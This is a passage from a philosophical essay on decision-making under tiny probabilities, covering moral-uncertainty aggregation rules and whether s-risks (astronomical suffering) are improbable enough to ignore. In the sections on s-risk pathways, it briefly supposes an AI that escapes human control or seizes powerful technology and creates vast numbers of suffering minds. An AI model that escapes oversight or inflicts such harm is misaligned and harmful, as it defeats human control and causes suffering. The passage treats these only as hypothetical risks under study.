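Since recklessness and timidity both have serious costs, a thoughtful person may remain unsure which to accept and still have to choose between acts A and B. It would be natural for someone who thinks recklessness is probably mistaken to act as if it were. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a popular view about this kind of uncertainty, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes a person's own preferences reckless. (A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.)

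### From doubt to recklessness

Suppose someone is unsure whether equality matters for its own sake. Two outcomes are equally good according to utilitarianism, but egalitarianism favours the more equal one. It seems that this person should prefer the more equal outcome, because one of the theories they take seriously favours it and the other has nothing against it. Beckstead and Thomas build on this thought with three assumptions:

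1. *Expected utility for theories*: every theory in which the person has some credence ranks simple prospects by expected utility, each with its own utility function.
2. *Expected utility for the person*: the person's own preferences also rank simple prospects by expected utility.
3. *The Pareto assumption*: if one prospect is at least as good as another according to every theory in which the person has some credence, they prefer it or are indifferent. If it is also better according to at least one of these theories, they prefer it.

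The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what follows from assumptions of this form. He was writing about a social planner whose preferences depend on those of the citizens, but the mathematics is the same if theories take the citizens' place. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the theories' utility functions and every function gives the baseline a utility of zero, the person's utility function must be

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

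where every weight *a* is a positive number. The Pareto assumption makes the person indifferent whenever all the theories are, so *u* can depend only on the theories' utilities. All these utilities are averaged over outcomes in the same way, so a prospect halfway between two others on every theory must also be halfway between them for the person. That forces *u* to be a weighted sum. The weights are positive because a theory with a weight of zero could never settle a tie among the others.

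Suppose now that one theory puts no limit on how bad suffering can be. Its utility falls without limit as the suffering grows, and multiplying it by a positive weight, however small, does not change this. The sum therefore has no lower limit either, and the person is negatively reckless. (The exception is a case where another theory counts vast suffering as good and cancels the first one out.)

### How large the rare harm must be

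A bounded theory uses the function from earlier, which gives *n* years of severe suffering a value of −*n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰). A linear theory treats every year as equally bad and gives *n* years a value of −*n*/10¹⁰. The two agree almost exactly about small harms but differ enormously about vast ones. If the linear theory has weight *w* and the bounded theory 1 − *w*, B is better when the vast harm exceeds the length in the table.

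| Weight on the linear theory | Length above which B is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 billion years |
| 1/2 | 1.8 trillion years |
| 1/100 | 89 trillion years |
| 1/1,000 | 890 trillion years |
| 1/1,000,000 | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 0 | None is long enough |

The vast harm in the opening case lasts 10¹⁵ years, so the linear theory determines the choice if its weight is more than about 0.09%. With a smaller weight, the theory would still determine the choice if the harm lasted long enough, but the required length would be greater.

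### Weights and credences

Harsanyi's theorem shows only that the weights are positive. It does not justify treating them as credences, for example by giving the linear theory a weight of 1/100 when one is 99% sure of the bounded theory. To turn credences into weights, a person also has to decide how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on the other.

The figures above depend on making the theories agree about a single year. One could instead make them agree about 10¹⁵ years, by giving *n* years a value of −*n*/10¹⁵ on the linear theory. With credences of 99% and 1% as the weights, B would then be better only if the vast harm exceeded 8.8 × 10¹⁸ years. So two people with the same credences could choose different acts in the opening case because they compared the theories differently.

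Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, considers such comparisons arbitrary. For example, if a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, total utilitarianism almost always outweighs average utilitarianism, and any other exchange rate seems arbitrary too. Gustafsson also objects that many sets of preferences satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and nothing favours one over the rest.

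This does not affect Beckstead and Thomas's conclusion, which holds for any positive weights, but it leaves open whether 10¹⁵ years is long enough to require B.

### Testing the assumptions

Beckstead and Thomas note that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the chance of each outcome does not depend on which theory is true. Suppose someone gives the bounded and linear theories a credence of one half each. One act will cause 10¹⁵ years of suffering if the linear theory is true and none otherwise. A second act will cause 10¹⁵ + 1 years if the bounded theory is true and none otherwise. Each harm has a probability of one half, so the first act is better according to both theories. Yet the person could sensibly prefer the second, because its harm occurs only if vast suffering is less bad than the linear theory implies. In the opening case, the chances of harm do not depend on which theory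 is true, so this exception does not undermine the argument there.

A more serious difficulty is that tail discounting does not rank prospects by expected utility, so the theorem does not cover someone torn between discounting and expected value theory. For that person, though, the theorem's other assumptions lead to an even stronger result. If every year of suffering is equally bad, both theories imply that an even chance of 20 years or none is exactly as bad as ten years for certain, and that any other even chance of two durations is as bad as their average. Someone who accepts every verdict the theories share must therefore be indifferent in all these cases. If they also maximise expected utility, each extra year must lower their utility by the same amount. They therefore rank simple prospects just as expected value theory does, even if they are 99% confident in discounting.

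This result also conflicts with the second half of the Pareto assumption. Expected value theory ranks one certain year of suffering equal to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion years, while tail discounting ranks the certain year as worse. Under the assumption, a person with some credence in both views should also rank the certain year as worse, but someone whose utility falls linearly with years of suffering is indifferent. So nobody with some credence in both views can both fully satisfy the Pareto assumption and maximise expected utility.

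The obvious assumption to give up is that the person maximises expected utility. Its defenders argue that its axioms are plausible whatever a person is uncertain about, but anyone drawn to discounting already doubts those axioms. Giving it up is not enough, though, if the person still averages the theories' valuations, weighted by their confidence in each. Suppose they are 99.9% confident in tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million, and give the other 0.1% to expected value theory. Act A leaves a prospect that counts as 0 years of suffering on the first view and 1,000,000 on the second, for an average of 1,000. Act B leaves one that counts as about 900 on both. If they average the valuations, the person should choose B, although they are almost certain that A is better.

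Averaging of this kind is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. One defence is that whatever solution to the problem of tiny probabilities turns out to be best in ordinary decision theory can also be used here. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that this works. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that people who are unsure about these views should act like fanatics. Beckstead and Thomas find the result unpalatable, and allow that one could reasonably treat it as an objection to using expected utility theory for uncertainty about values.

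### Following the most credible theory

In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman defended a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, which says that a person should do what the theory they have most credence in permits and ignore the other theories. This rule gives up both the Pareto assumption and expected utility for the person. Someone with 60% credence in tail discounting and 40% in expected value theory would choose A, however large the vast harm was.

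The rule's result depends on how one counts theories. If the 60% is divided equally among four versions of discounting with different thresholds, each version has only 15%. Expected value theory then becomes the favourite, so the person should choose B, even if all four thresholds are high enough to make A the better choice. Gustafsson answers a similar objection about a different family of theories by suggesting that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified, since arbitrariness is a defect. This reply is awkward for people who favour discounting, because the choice of threshold is the most arbitrary part of their view.

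Gustafsson now rejects the rule for another reason. Suppose someone gives two theories equal credence and knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. They will then choose between two acts:

| | Value on the newly favoured theory | Value on the other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bold act | 5 | 1 |
| Safe act | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires the bold act whichever theory the argument favours. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it. Always choosing the bold act therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, while always choosing the safe act is worth 4 on each. Always choosing the bold act is worse on both theories, so this conclusion doesn't require comparing values across them.

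This is a strong objection, and Gustafsson shows that it also applies to several other rules that avoid such comparisons. One such rule gives each theory equal weight by rescaling the theories so that their values vary equally across the available acts. Baker argues that such rescaling also fails to solve the problem of tiny probabilities. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected moral value may still be the best approach, provided that people keep their exchange rates fixed, even if arbitrary. Anyone who follows this advice again faces the problem of recklessness.

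### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), Szabo, Such and colleagues keep the comparisons between theories but limit the influence of extreme valuations. They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a theory of strict duties.

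| | Utilitarian value | Duty-based value | Average weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room that may hold four people | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Room with the collapsed person | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The average favours the room with the collapsed person, so a theory with 1% of the credence decides the matter. Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- *The k-trimmed mean*: for each act, set aside the theories that give it the lowest values, up to a total credence of *k*, and do the same with the highest. Then add up the remaining values, each multiplied by its credence.
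- *The weighted median*: value each act at the point where no more than half the credence belongs to theories that value it higher, and no more than half to theories that value it lower.

With *k* = 0.1, both rules send the robot to the room that may hold four people.

To compare rules in general, Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever acts and theories one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that then determine the ranking alone, against the verdict of the original theories. They prove the following:

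| Rule | How much credence the added theories need to take over |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Any positive amount, however small |
| Maximin (choose the act whose lowest value on any theory is highest) | Any positive amount, however small |
| *k*-trimmed mean | More than *k* |
| Weighted median | No amount below one half is always enough |

If one theory has more than half the credence, the median is that theory's value, whatever the other theories imply. A theory with little credence may still break a tie between evenly matched rivals, which Szabo and colleagues consider reasonable.

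In the opening case, someone with 60% credence in tail discounting and 40% in expected value theory would choose A under the median rule. But under this rule, a theory with just over half the credence decides the choice as if it were certain, which Szabo and colleagues concede may be a serious drawback. Gustafsson's objection also applies, because the newly favoured theory has 60% of the credence, so the median rule requires the bold act every time.

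Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise, but this brings back a threshold, now on credences instead of probabilities. With *k* = 0.1, expected value theory has no influence if we give it 10% credence. At 11%, the rule no longer trims it, and it determines what we should do if the harm is large enough. It is hard to see why one percentage point of credence should matter so much.

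### Whether doubt about values should matter

All these rules assume that people should adjust their choices to their uncertainty about values. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies this. Carla is baking a cake and is fairly sure, but not certain, that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic. Weatherson thinks she must not use it, because she is unsure whether it would poison anyone. Martha is fairly sure, but not certain, that eating steak is permissible. She knows what eating it involves and is unsure only about its moral significance. Weatherson holds that if eating steak is in fact permissible, her doubt gives her no reason to avoid it.

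Part of Weatherson's argument is against the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong whenever another option is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this principle and knows that eating tofu is permissible. If she has any doubt that eating steak is permissible, she can deduce that it is wrong, so she can never be merely unsure about it. Weatherson finds this absurd. The objection is convincing, but Beckstead and Thomas do not need the principle, since their assumptions are about coherent preferences and not about which acts are wrong.

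Weatherson also thinks that people who hedge against moral error have an unattractive motive, because they care about avoiding wrongdoing as such. This criticism seems less fair to someone choosing between A and B, who may care only about the possible victims and be unsure how to weigh a great many unlikely ones against fewer likely ones.

On Weatherson's view, a person should choose A if discounting is correct and B if expected value theory is, whatever their credences. This blocks Beckstead and Thomas's argument, but it gives no guidance to someone who doesn't know which theory is correct. Bruce Russell (2020), reviewing Weatherson's later book *Normative Externalism*, suggests that people are blameless if they do the best they can with the evidence they have and should have. (He is not the Russell who wrote *On two arguments for fanaticism*.) That standard would excuse a person who weighed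 the arguments carefully and chose the wrong act, but it would not help them decide between A and B.

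## Are s-risks improbable enough to be ignored?

People who are unsure whether to discount small probabilities could leave that question open if the answer made no difference to s-risks. The case for setting s-risks aside has two premises:

1. People may ignore a harm if its probability is below some threshold.
2. The probability of an s-risk is below that threshold.

If people may ignore small enough probabilities, and s-risks are that improbable, then they may ignore s-risks. The objections to discounting concern the first premise. The second is a factual claim that could be false even if discounting is correct.

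Any probability given for an s-risk also needs a time period. Kosonen makes this point about extinction, which will almost certainly happen eventually. An s-risk might never happen, but its probability also grows with the length of the period. If the chance were one in a million every year, it would be about 0.1% over a thousand years and 63% over a million, provided civilisation lasted that long. As with the risk of driving, the fair test is the total probability. For s-risks, that means the probability over the whole future, since suffering is no less bad for happening later.

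### Reasons to think s-risks very improbable

Nobody has ever observed an s-risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which argues for taking s-risks seriously, concedes that the scenarios are speculative and unprecedented and that some sound like science fiction. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk, Max Daniel admits that worrying about cosmic suffering first seemed absurd when people could not even reach Mars. Daniel replies that people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate events without precedent. This is a reason to distrust the feeling of absurdity, but it does not show that the probability is high. Vivid stories can also make people overestimate a risk. Daniel begins the talk with a television story in which a man makes an uploaded human mind endure months of solitary confinement within seconds, then adds that no scenario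 people now imagine is likely to happen exactly as imagined.

The historical record is too short to show much about how likely s-risks are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare 200 years of industrial history with the 500 million years that life on Earth may still have. If an s-risk had had a 1.5% chance of happening in each of those 200 years, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a yearly chance much higher than 1.5%, but it cannot distinguish one in a thousand from one in a trillion. For most of those 200 years, people also lacked the technology that most s-risk scenarios require.

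Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give a more direct reason for optimism, which is that few future agents will want what people today would, on reflection, consider bad. Future agents might share those reflective values, or care about things to which people today are indifferent. To want suffering for its own sake, they would have to value almost exactly what people today want to avoid, and only a tiny fraction of possible preferences are like that. An artificial intelligence (AI) that wanted only to make paperclips would have no more aversion to flourishing lives than people have to paperclips.

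Current human values also give this view some support. Societies forbid people to hurt one another but not to help one another, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz see a long historical trend away from cruelty. They attribute most of the suffering humans now cause to indifference or laziness, though they admit this is hard to quantify. They also expect that a civilisation that has survived long enough to settle space will be good at cooperating.

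This makes deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale unlikely, but less unlikely than we would guess from counting the people who want it. Dictators have inflicted suffering on whole countries against the wishes of most inhabitants. A powerful technology might likewise give a few people, or one AI, influence far out of proportion to their numbers.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the expected value of space settlement is probably positive on many moral views, but this is compatible with a substantial probability of an s-risk. For example, a future with a 90% chance of being worth 100 units and a 10% chance of being terrible, at −100 units, has an expected value of 80. In a reply, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues describe why preventing extinction could do more harm than good in expectation. Whichever side is right about the expected value, the probability of an s-risk could be well above the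 threshold for ignoring it.

A model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz also shows that changing one assumption could reverse their optimism. They extrapolate from today's humans and animals to a future with space settlement. The expected value is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human then counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. The result turns negative because the settlers spread wild animals that suffer, which they could do without wanting anything to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, which could also change the result.

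### Suffering that nobody intends

The Center for Reducing Suffering uses Tobias Baumann's classification, which divides s-risks by how the suffering arises. The possible s-risks in the last column come mostly from the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide.

| Type | How the suffering arises | Familiar example | Possible s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agential | Someone inflicts it on purpose | Tyranny, terrorism | A vengeful ruler or AI gains control of powerful technology |
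| Incidental | It is a by-product of another goal | Factory farming | A civilisation uses vast numbers of suffering minds for computation |
| Natural | It arises without any agent | Starvation and disease in the wild | A powerful civilisation does nothing about vast natural suffering |

The argument that few agents want suffering mainly concerns agential s-risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk, Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering, but he thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The first artificial minds that can suffer might be unable to communicate, so their makers might not notice their suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might run simulations containing sentient beings to improve its production methods, or create worker programs that learn from pain as people learn not to touch a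 hot plate. Agents who all dislike suffering may also cause it when they threaten or fight one another. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources because they leave everyone worse off, but people still fight wars, many of which also leave everyone worse off.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, these mechanisms have already caused immense suffering, and only the scale of an s-risk would be new. Factory farming shows how much the scale can change within a lifetime. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide reports that at least 10 billion land animals were killed for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Because the mechanisms already exist, s-risks require no new laws of nature, unlike the threats of a mugger with magic powers. But a familiar mechanism may need several further conditions before it can operate on a cosmic scale.

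For example, an AI that has escaped human control would cause an incidental s-risk only if artificial minds can feel, its work makes them suffer severely, and it uses enormous numbers of them. Daniel argues that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, though the guide calls the matter controversial. Suppose the chance of losing control of such an AI is 5%, and the three conditions have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 50%, each given the ones before it. The probability of an s-risk by this route is then

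0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00225

or about 1 in 440. The inputs are invented, and someone who doubts artificial sentience would choose lower ones. But to bring the result below 1 in 10,000, they would have to give the three conditions together a probability below 1 in 500.

### Many pathways

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that ruling out one s-risk would not rule out all the others. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, for instance, people could still spread factory farming to other planets, or an authoritarian government could make its oppression permanent. An s-risk of some kind might therefore be much more probable than any single scenario.

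If there are *n* independent pathways and each has probability *p*, the chance that at least one leads to an s-risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten independent pathways each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. But if the ten are fully correlated, so that they all occur or none does, the chance is only 0.1%.

Real pathways are probably in between. Most require civilisation to survive and either settle space or create digital minds. Suppose all ten pathways depend on one shared condition and are otherwise independent. In each row below, every pathway has an overall probability of 0.1%.

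| Probability of the shared condition | Probability of each pathway if the condition holds | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.996% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.956% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.65% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

A shared condition therefore makes a great difference if it is improbable and nearly all the pathways depend on it, but little if it is fairly likely, as the survival of civilisation may be.

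The combined probability of several pathways to an s-risk cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Ten pathways with a chance of one in a billion each give at most one in 100 million, and it would take at least 100,000 such pathways to reach 1 in 10,000. The Center for Reducing Suffering writes that people should not dismiss the category even if every path to astronomical suffering is highly unlikely. That is good advice if "highly unlikely" means one in a thousand, but much less convincing if it means one in a trillion. Dividing one pathway into several does not raise the combined probability, since each part then has a smaller probability.

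The organisation adds that there may be pathways nobody can foresee yet, because they depend on technologies that don't exist. Any such pathways would add to the total, but nobody can say by how much.

### Larger populations and the size of an s-risk

The Center for Reducing Suffering also expects technology and population growth to increase the danger. New technology creates new ways to cause suffering, as nuclear weapons did in the twentieth century, so we can infer little about the future from the absence of earlier s-risks. But technology can also prevent suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think lab-grown meat will probably become more efficient than raising animals. Technology therefore makes s-risks possible, but it is unclear how likely they are.

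A larger population raises the stakes more clearly than the probability. In a population of 10²⁰ beings, a disaster that affected one in ten billion would have ten billion victims, more than the number of people now alive. Whether a larger population also makes an s-risk more likely depends on the definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's talk compares s-risks with all the suffering on Earth so far, a fixed amount that is easier to exceed with a larger population. Althaus and Gloor instead compare them with expected future suffering, a threshold that tends to rise with the population.

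Defining s-risks by comparison with expected suffering can also limit how probable they could be. Since the amount of suffering cannot be negative, the chance that it will be at least *k* times its expected amount is at most 1 in *k*. A higher chance would by itself make the expected amount larger. If an s-risk had to involve at least 20,000 times the expected suffering, its probability could be no more than 1 in 20,000, whatever the facts about AI or space settlement. Althaus and Gloor's definition sets no such limit because it requires only a "significant" amount, which could be a small fraction of the expected amount.

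The fixed amount is uncertain too, because it depends on which animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of 100 million to 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. If insects suffer, and have done so for hundreds of millions of years, an event must cause far more suffering to exceed all past suffering than if only humans and farm animals count.

To see how much the required size matters, suppose there is a 1% chance of an event large enough to qualify as an s-risk, and that this chance halves with every tenfold increase in the required size. The chance of an event at least ten million times that minimum size is then 1 in 12,800. Someone who used Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore that event but not the smaller ones. Yet with each tenfold increase in size, the product of size and chance grows fivefold.

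### Estimates beside the proposed thresholds

The Center for Reducing Suffering gives no figure, and writes, "We cannot calculate the precise probability of an s-risk." In the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk, Daniel argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about AI already expect. In its guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which is compatible with Daniel's claim because it covers only the worst cases. People in online discussions have suggested a tenth or a hundredth of the probability of extinction, but these are guesses with no calculation behind them.

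One can still ask how much less likely than an AI catastrophe an s-risk would have to be for a discounter to ignore it. Kosonen collects three estimates for AI:

- The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill consider 0.1% a very conservative estimate for a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next 100 years.
- In a survey of AI experts published in 2018, before today's AI systems existed, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, with no time limit.
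- The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that there was a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years.

An s-risk would fall below a given threshold if it were less likely than an AI catastrophe by more than the factor shown in the table.

| Probability of AI catastrophe | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (about 1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
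| 0.1% | 10 | 145 | 2 trillion |
| 5% | 500 | 7,200 | 100 trillion |
| 10% | 1,000 | 14,500 | 200 trillion |

If s-risks are a hundred times less likely than an AI catastrophe, their probability is above all three thresholds on both Ord's estimate and the survey's. On the most conservative estimate, their probability is 1 in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet would not.

It is hard to see what could justify putting the probability of s-risks below Monton's threshold. Suppose someone is 90% confident in an argument that the chance of an s-risk is one in a trillion, but thinks the chance would be 1% if the argument were mistaken. Their overall probability is then about 0.1%. At 99.9999% confidence, it would still be about one in 100 million. To ignore s-risks under such a low threshold, a person must be almost certain that no argument for a higher probability is correct. Such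 certainty seems unreasonable when there is so little direct evidence.

The estimates for AI are weak evidence. In a database of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2023, Michael Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures, and that it is often unclear exactly what they were estimating. Agreement between the estimates may therefore mean little. Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction, so it may already include some s-risks. People who decide to study s-risks probably consider them more likely than other people do, which is a reason for caution about their comparisons too.

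### Extinction and s-risks under tail discounting

Kosonen examines a similar objection to preventing extinction and other existential catastrophes. This objection, which Kosonen calls the Low Risks Argument, is that such catastrophes are so improbable that people should ignore them. Kosonen's first reply is that their total probability is above any reasonable threshold. Ord puts it at one in six for the next 100 years. Some particular causes are far less likely, and Kosonen gives a probability of 1 in 15 billion for extinction from a large asteroid in the same period. A naive discounter could also ignore the whole risk by treating extinction in each hour as a separate outcome with a negligible probability. Kosonen argues that an acceptable theory must not let anyone dismiss a one-in-six risk in this way.

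The same reply works for s-risks only if their total probability is high enough, and no estimate of that probability is as high or as well known as Ord's estimate of existential risk.

Kosonen also argues that tail discounting would still take near-term extinction into account even if it were very improbable. Extinction is probably in neither tail, because the future could be worse than extinction if suffering outweighs happiness, or much better if technology improves lives, and neither possibility is negligible.

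This second reply does not apply to s-risks, because they are among the worst possible outcomes. In the example below, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

| Outcome, from worst to best | Probability | Under tail discounting |
|---|---|---|
| S-risk | 0.000001 | Ignored |
| Moderately bad future | 0.2 | Counts |
| Near-term extinction | 0.000001 | Counts |
| Good future | 0.799998 | Counts |

Extinction and the s-risk are equally improbable, but tail discounting ignores only the s-risk because no other outcome is at least as bad as it. Someone could therefore accept Kosonen's defence of preventing extinction and still ignore s-risks.

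Tail discounters would ignore the worst s-risks even if s-risks as a whole were fairly likely. In the earlier example, which started with a 1% chance, a tail discounter using Buffon's threshold would ignore events at least ten million times as large as the smallest s-risk. If sizes rise in tenfold steps up to ten million times the smallest, the largest events account for about nine tenths of the expected suffering from s-risks. One premise of the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide is that the most effective way to reduce long-term suffering is to aim to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. A tail discounter could take many s-risks seriously and still reject that premise.

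### If the future is small

The second objection Kosonen discusses is the Small Future Argument. According to this argument, if we ignore improbable developments such as space settlement and digital minds, the expected number of future people is too small for preventing extinction to be the best use of money.

To test this, Kosonen considers someone with $10,000 to give away. The money would save about 2.5 lives if spent on malaria bednets. Kosonen estimates how much the same sum could lower the risk of extinction from various causes, then works out how many future people there must be for lowering that risk to do more good than buying bednets. The last column of the table assumes that humanity stays on Earth, with 11 billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years.

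| Use of the money | Future people required | How long humanity must be expected to last |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 125 trillion | About 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 83,000 trillion | About 600 million years |

If humanity faced only natural extinction risks, it could expect to last another 87,000 years, which would mean about 12 trillion future people. This is enough for AI safety but not for the other two. If humanity lasts a million years, about the average for hominin species, it is enough for pandemic prevention as well. Kosonen concedes that humans are not a typical species and that human-made dangers could shorten their future. But humanity can expect to last 265 years as long as the risk of extinction is no more than 0.38% a year, and Ord's one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over a century is about 0.18% a year.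 For AI, the reply is convincing if Kosonen is right about what the money can achieve.

It is much less helpful for s-risks. Extinction would prevent all later lives, so it is an enormous loss even if everyone would have stayed on Earth. But most s-risk scenarios could not happen without space settlement and digital minds. Continued factory farming is an exception. At the 2020 rate, it would kill about 6 quadrillion land animals over 87,000 years, some 500 times the number of future people in Kosonen's calculation. Whether that would vastly exceed all past suffering depends on how much wild animals have suffered. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think animal farming will more likely than not end or substantially decrease.

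People who want to prioritise s-risks therefore need the probability of space settlement or digital minds to be above the threshold. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen, since we know of no reason why either would be physically impossible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise consider space settlement not too unlikely if humanity survives. These judgements seem reasonable, but a future with either could also go well. If there is a 10% chance of space settlement or digital minds, s-risks that depend on them fall below Buffon's threshold only if fewer than one in a thousand of those futures would contain suffering on the required scale.

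## The chance that one's own effort makes the difference

Even if an s-risk is fairly likely, one person's donation or career will almost certainly not prevent it. Someone who is reluctant to act on tiny probabilities may therefore accept that the danger is real but object that their own chance of averting it is negligible.

### A likely disaster and a small influence

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, gives the example of a young person considering joining her country's diplomatic service to help reduce the risk of nuclear war. That risk may be substantial over the next century, but the chance that her career will decide whether a global nuclear war happens is very small. She would probably do some good in another career.

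Suppose her work would lower the chance of war from 10% to 9.9999999% and could never cause a war. Her chance of making the difference, meaning the probability that her own act prevents the harm, is then one in a billion. Act B in the opening case has the same chance of making the difference, although the war is a hundred million times as likely as the harm that B prevents. B's chance of making the difference equals the probability of that harm because B removes the whole risk.

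In expected value theory, reducing the probability of a harm by one in a billion is worth a billionth as much as preventing the harm, whether the probability starts at 10% or at one in a billion. Tarsney thinks people who find it absurd to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one will probably feel the same about a tiny increase in a chance that is already large. Such increases are also much more common in real life. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, but the candidate could win without it.

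Kosonen estimates that donating $10,000 to AI safety would lower the probability of a catastrophe in the next 100 years by 1 in 10 billion. The same donation would lower it by 1 in 50 trillion if it went to pandemic prevention, and by 1 in 33,000 trillion if it went to asteroid detection. All three figures are far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, and the last is also below Monton's. Yet on the estimate Kosonen uses, the AI catastrophe itself has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

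### Where discounting views disagree

Suppose an act lowers the probability of 10¹⁵ years of suffering by one in a billion, no other outcome is as bad, and the threshold for discounting is one in 100,000. The table shows how many expected years of suffering the act averts on each view.

| View | Harm starts at 1 in 1,000 | Harm starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value theory | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
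| Tail discounting | About 1,000,000 | None, except to break ties |
| Difference-making discounting | None, except to break ties | None, except to break ties |

In the first column, the harm occupies the worst 0.001 of the probability. Tail discounting drops only the worst and best 0.00001, so nearly all of the harm remains, and the act still removes one billionth from what is left. (The exact figure is 1,000,020 years, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.) In the second column, the whole harm is in the part that tail discounting drops, both before and after the act.

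Tail discounting therefore favours act A in the opening case only because the vast harm is so improbable. If that harm had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and B lowered that probability by one in a billion, B would be more than a thousand times better. Tarsney makes the same point about extinction, writing that tail discounting can be "just as fanatical as ordinary expected value maximization".

Naive discounting also has a problem near the threshold. If the act lowers the harm's probability from 0.0000100005 to 0.0000099995, naive discounting counts the harm in full before the act and not at all afterwards. On that count, the act averts about 10 billion expected years, ten thousand times the figure from expected value theory. Tail discounting gives a more sensible 500,000.

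Difference-making discounting, the view Barrett favours, ignores the act in both columns because it compares the threshold with the chance of making the difference. In Kosonen's version, a person first divides the possibilities according to what the act would change. With a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the division is:

| Possibility | Probability | Effect of the act |
|---|---|---|
| The harm happens whether or not the person acts | 0.000999999 | None |
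| The harm happens only if the person does nothing | 0.000000001 | Prevents 10¹⁵ years of suffering |
| The harm does not happen in either case | 0.999 | None |

The person then ignores the middle row and treats the act as having no effect, so sparing someone a single day of pain for certain would be better. Kosonen calls this objection to preventing existential catastrophes the No Difference Argument.

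This view needs a rule for what to compare each act with. If people compare their options in pairs, their preferences can be cyclic, as with the three tickets described earlier. Kosonen shows that the same can happen to a donor who ignores any chance below a deliberately high threshold of 2%:

| Donation | Lives saved for certain | Probability of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 2 | 5% |
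| Mixed programme | 1 | 4% |
| AI safety research | 0 | 3% |

The donor prefers the research to the charity because they count a difference of two percentage points. They prefer the charity to the mixed programme, and the mixed programme to the research, because in each case they ignore a difference of one percentage point and choose the option that saves more lives. Comparing each option with doing nothing removes this cycle. But Kosonen shows that if a person also groups possibilities by how good their outcomes are, they may prefer an option that never turns out better than another and sometimes turns out worse.

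### A million small contributions

Kosonen's main reply to the No Difference Argument is that the result can be bad when many people follow it. In one example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped, and many people control defence systems that they could use against it at a small sacrifice. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but if enough people try, one will probably succeed. If everyone ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. Derek Parfit used the term Each-We Dilemmas for cases like this, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but everyone together does worse.

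The same can happen with the vast harm. Suppose a million people can each lower its probability by one in a billion, and their contributions add up to a reduction of 1 in 1,000, which averts 10¹² expected years of suffering. Each person's share is far below the threshold of one in 100,000, so if each could instead spare someone one year of suffering for certain, they would all do that. Together they would prevent a million years of suffering, a millionth of what they could have averted in expectation.

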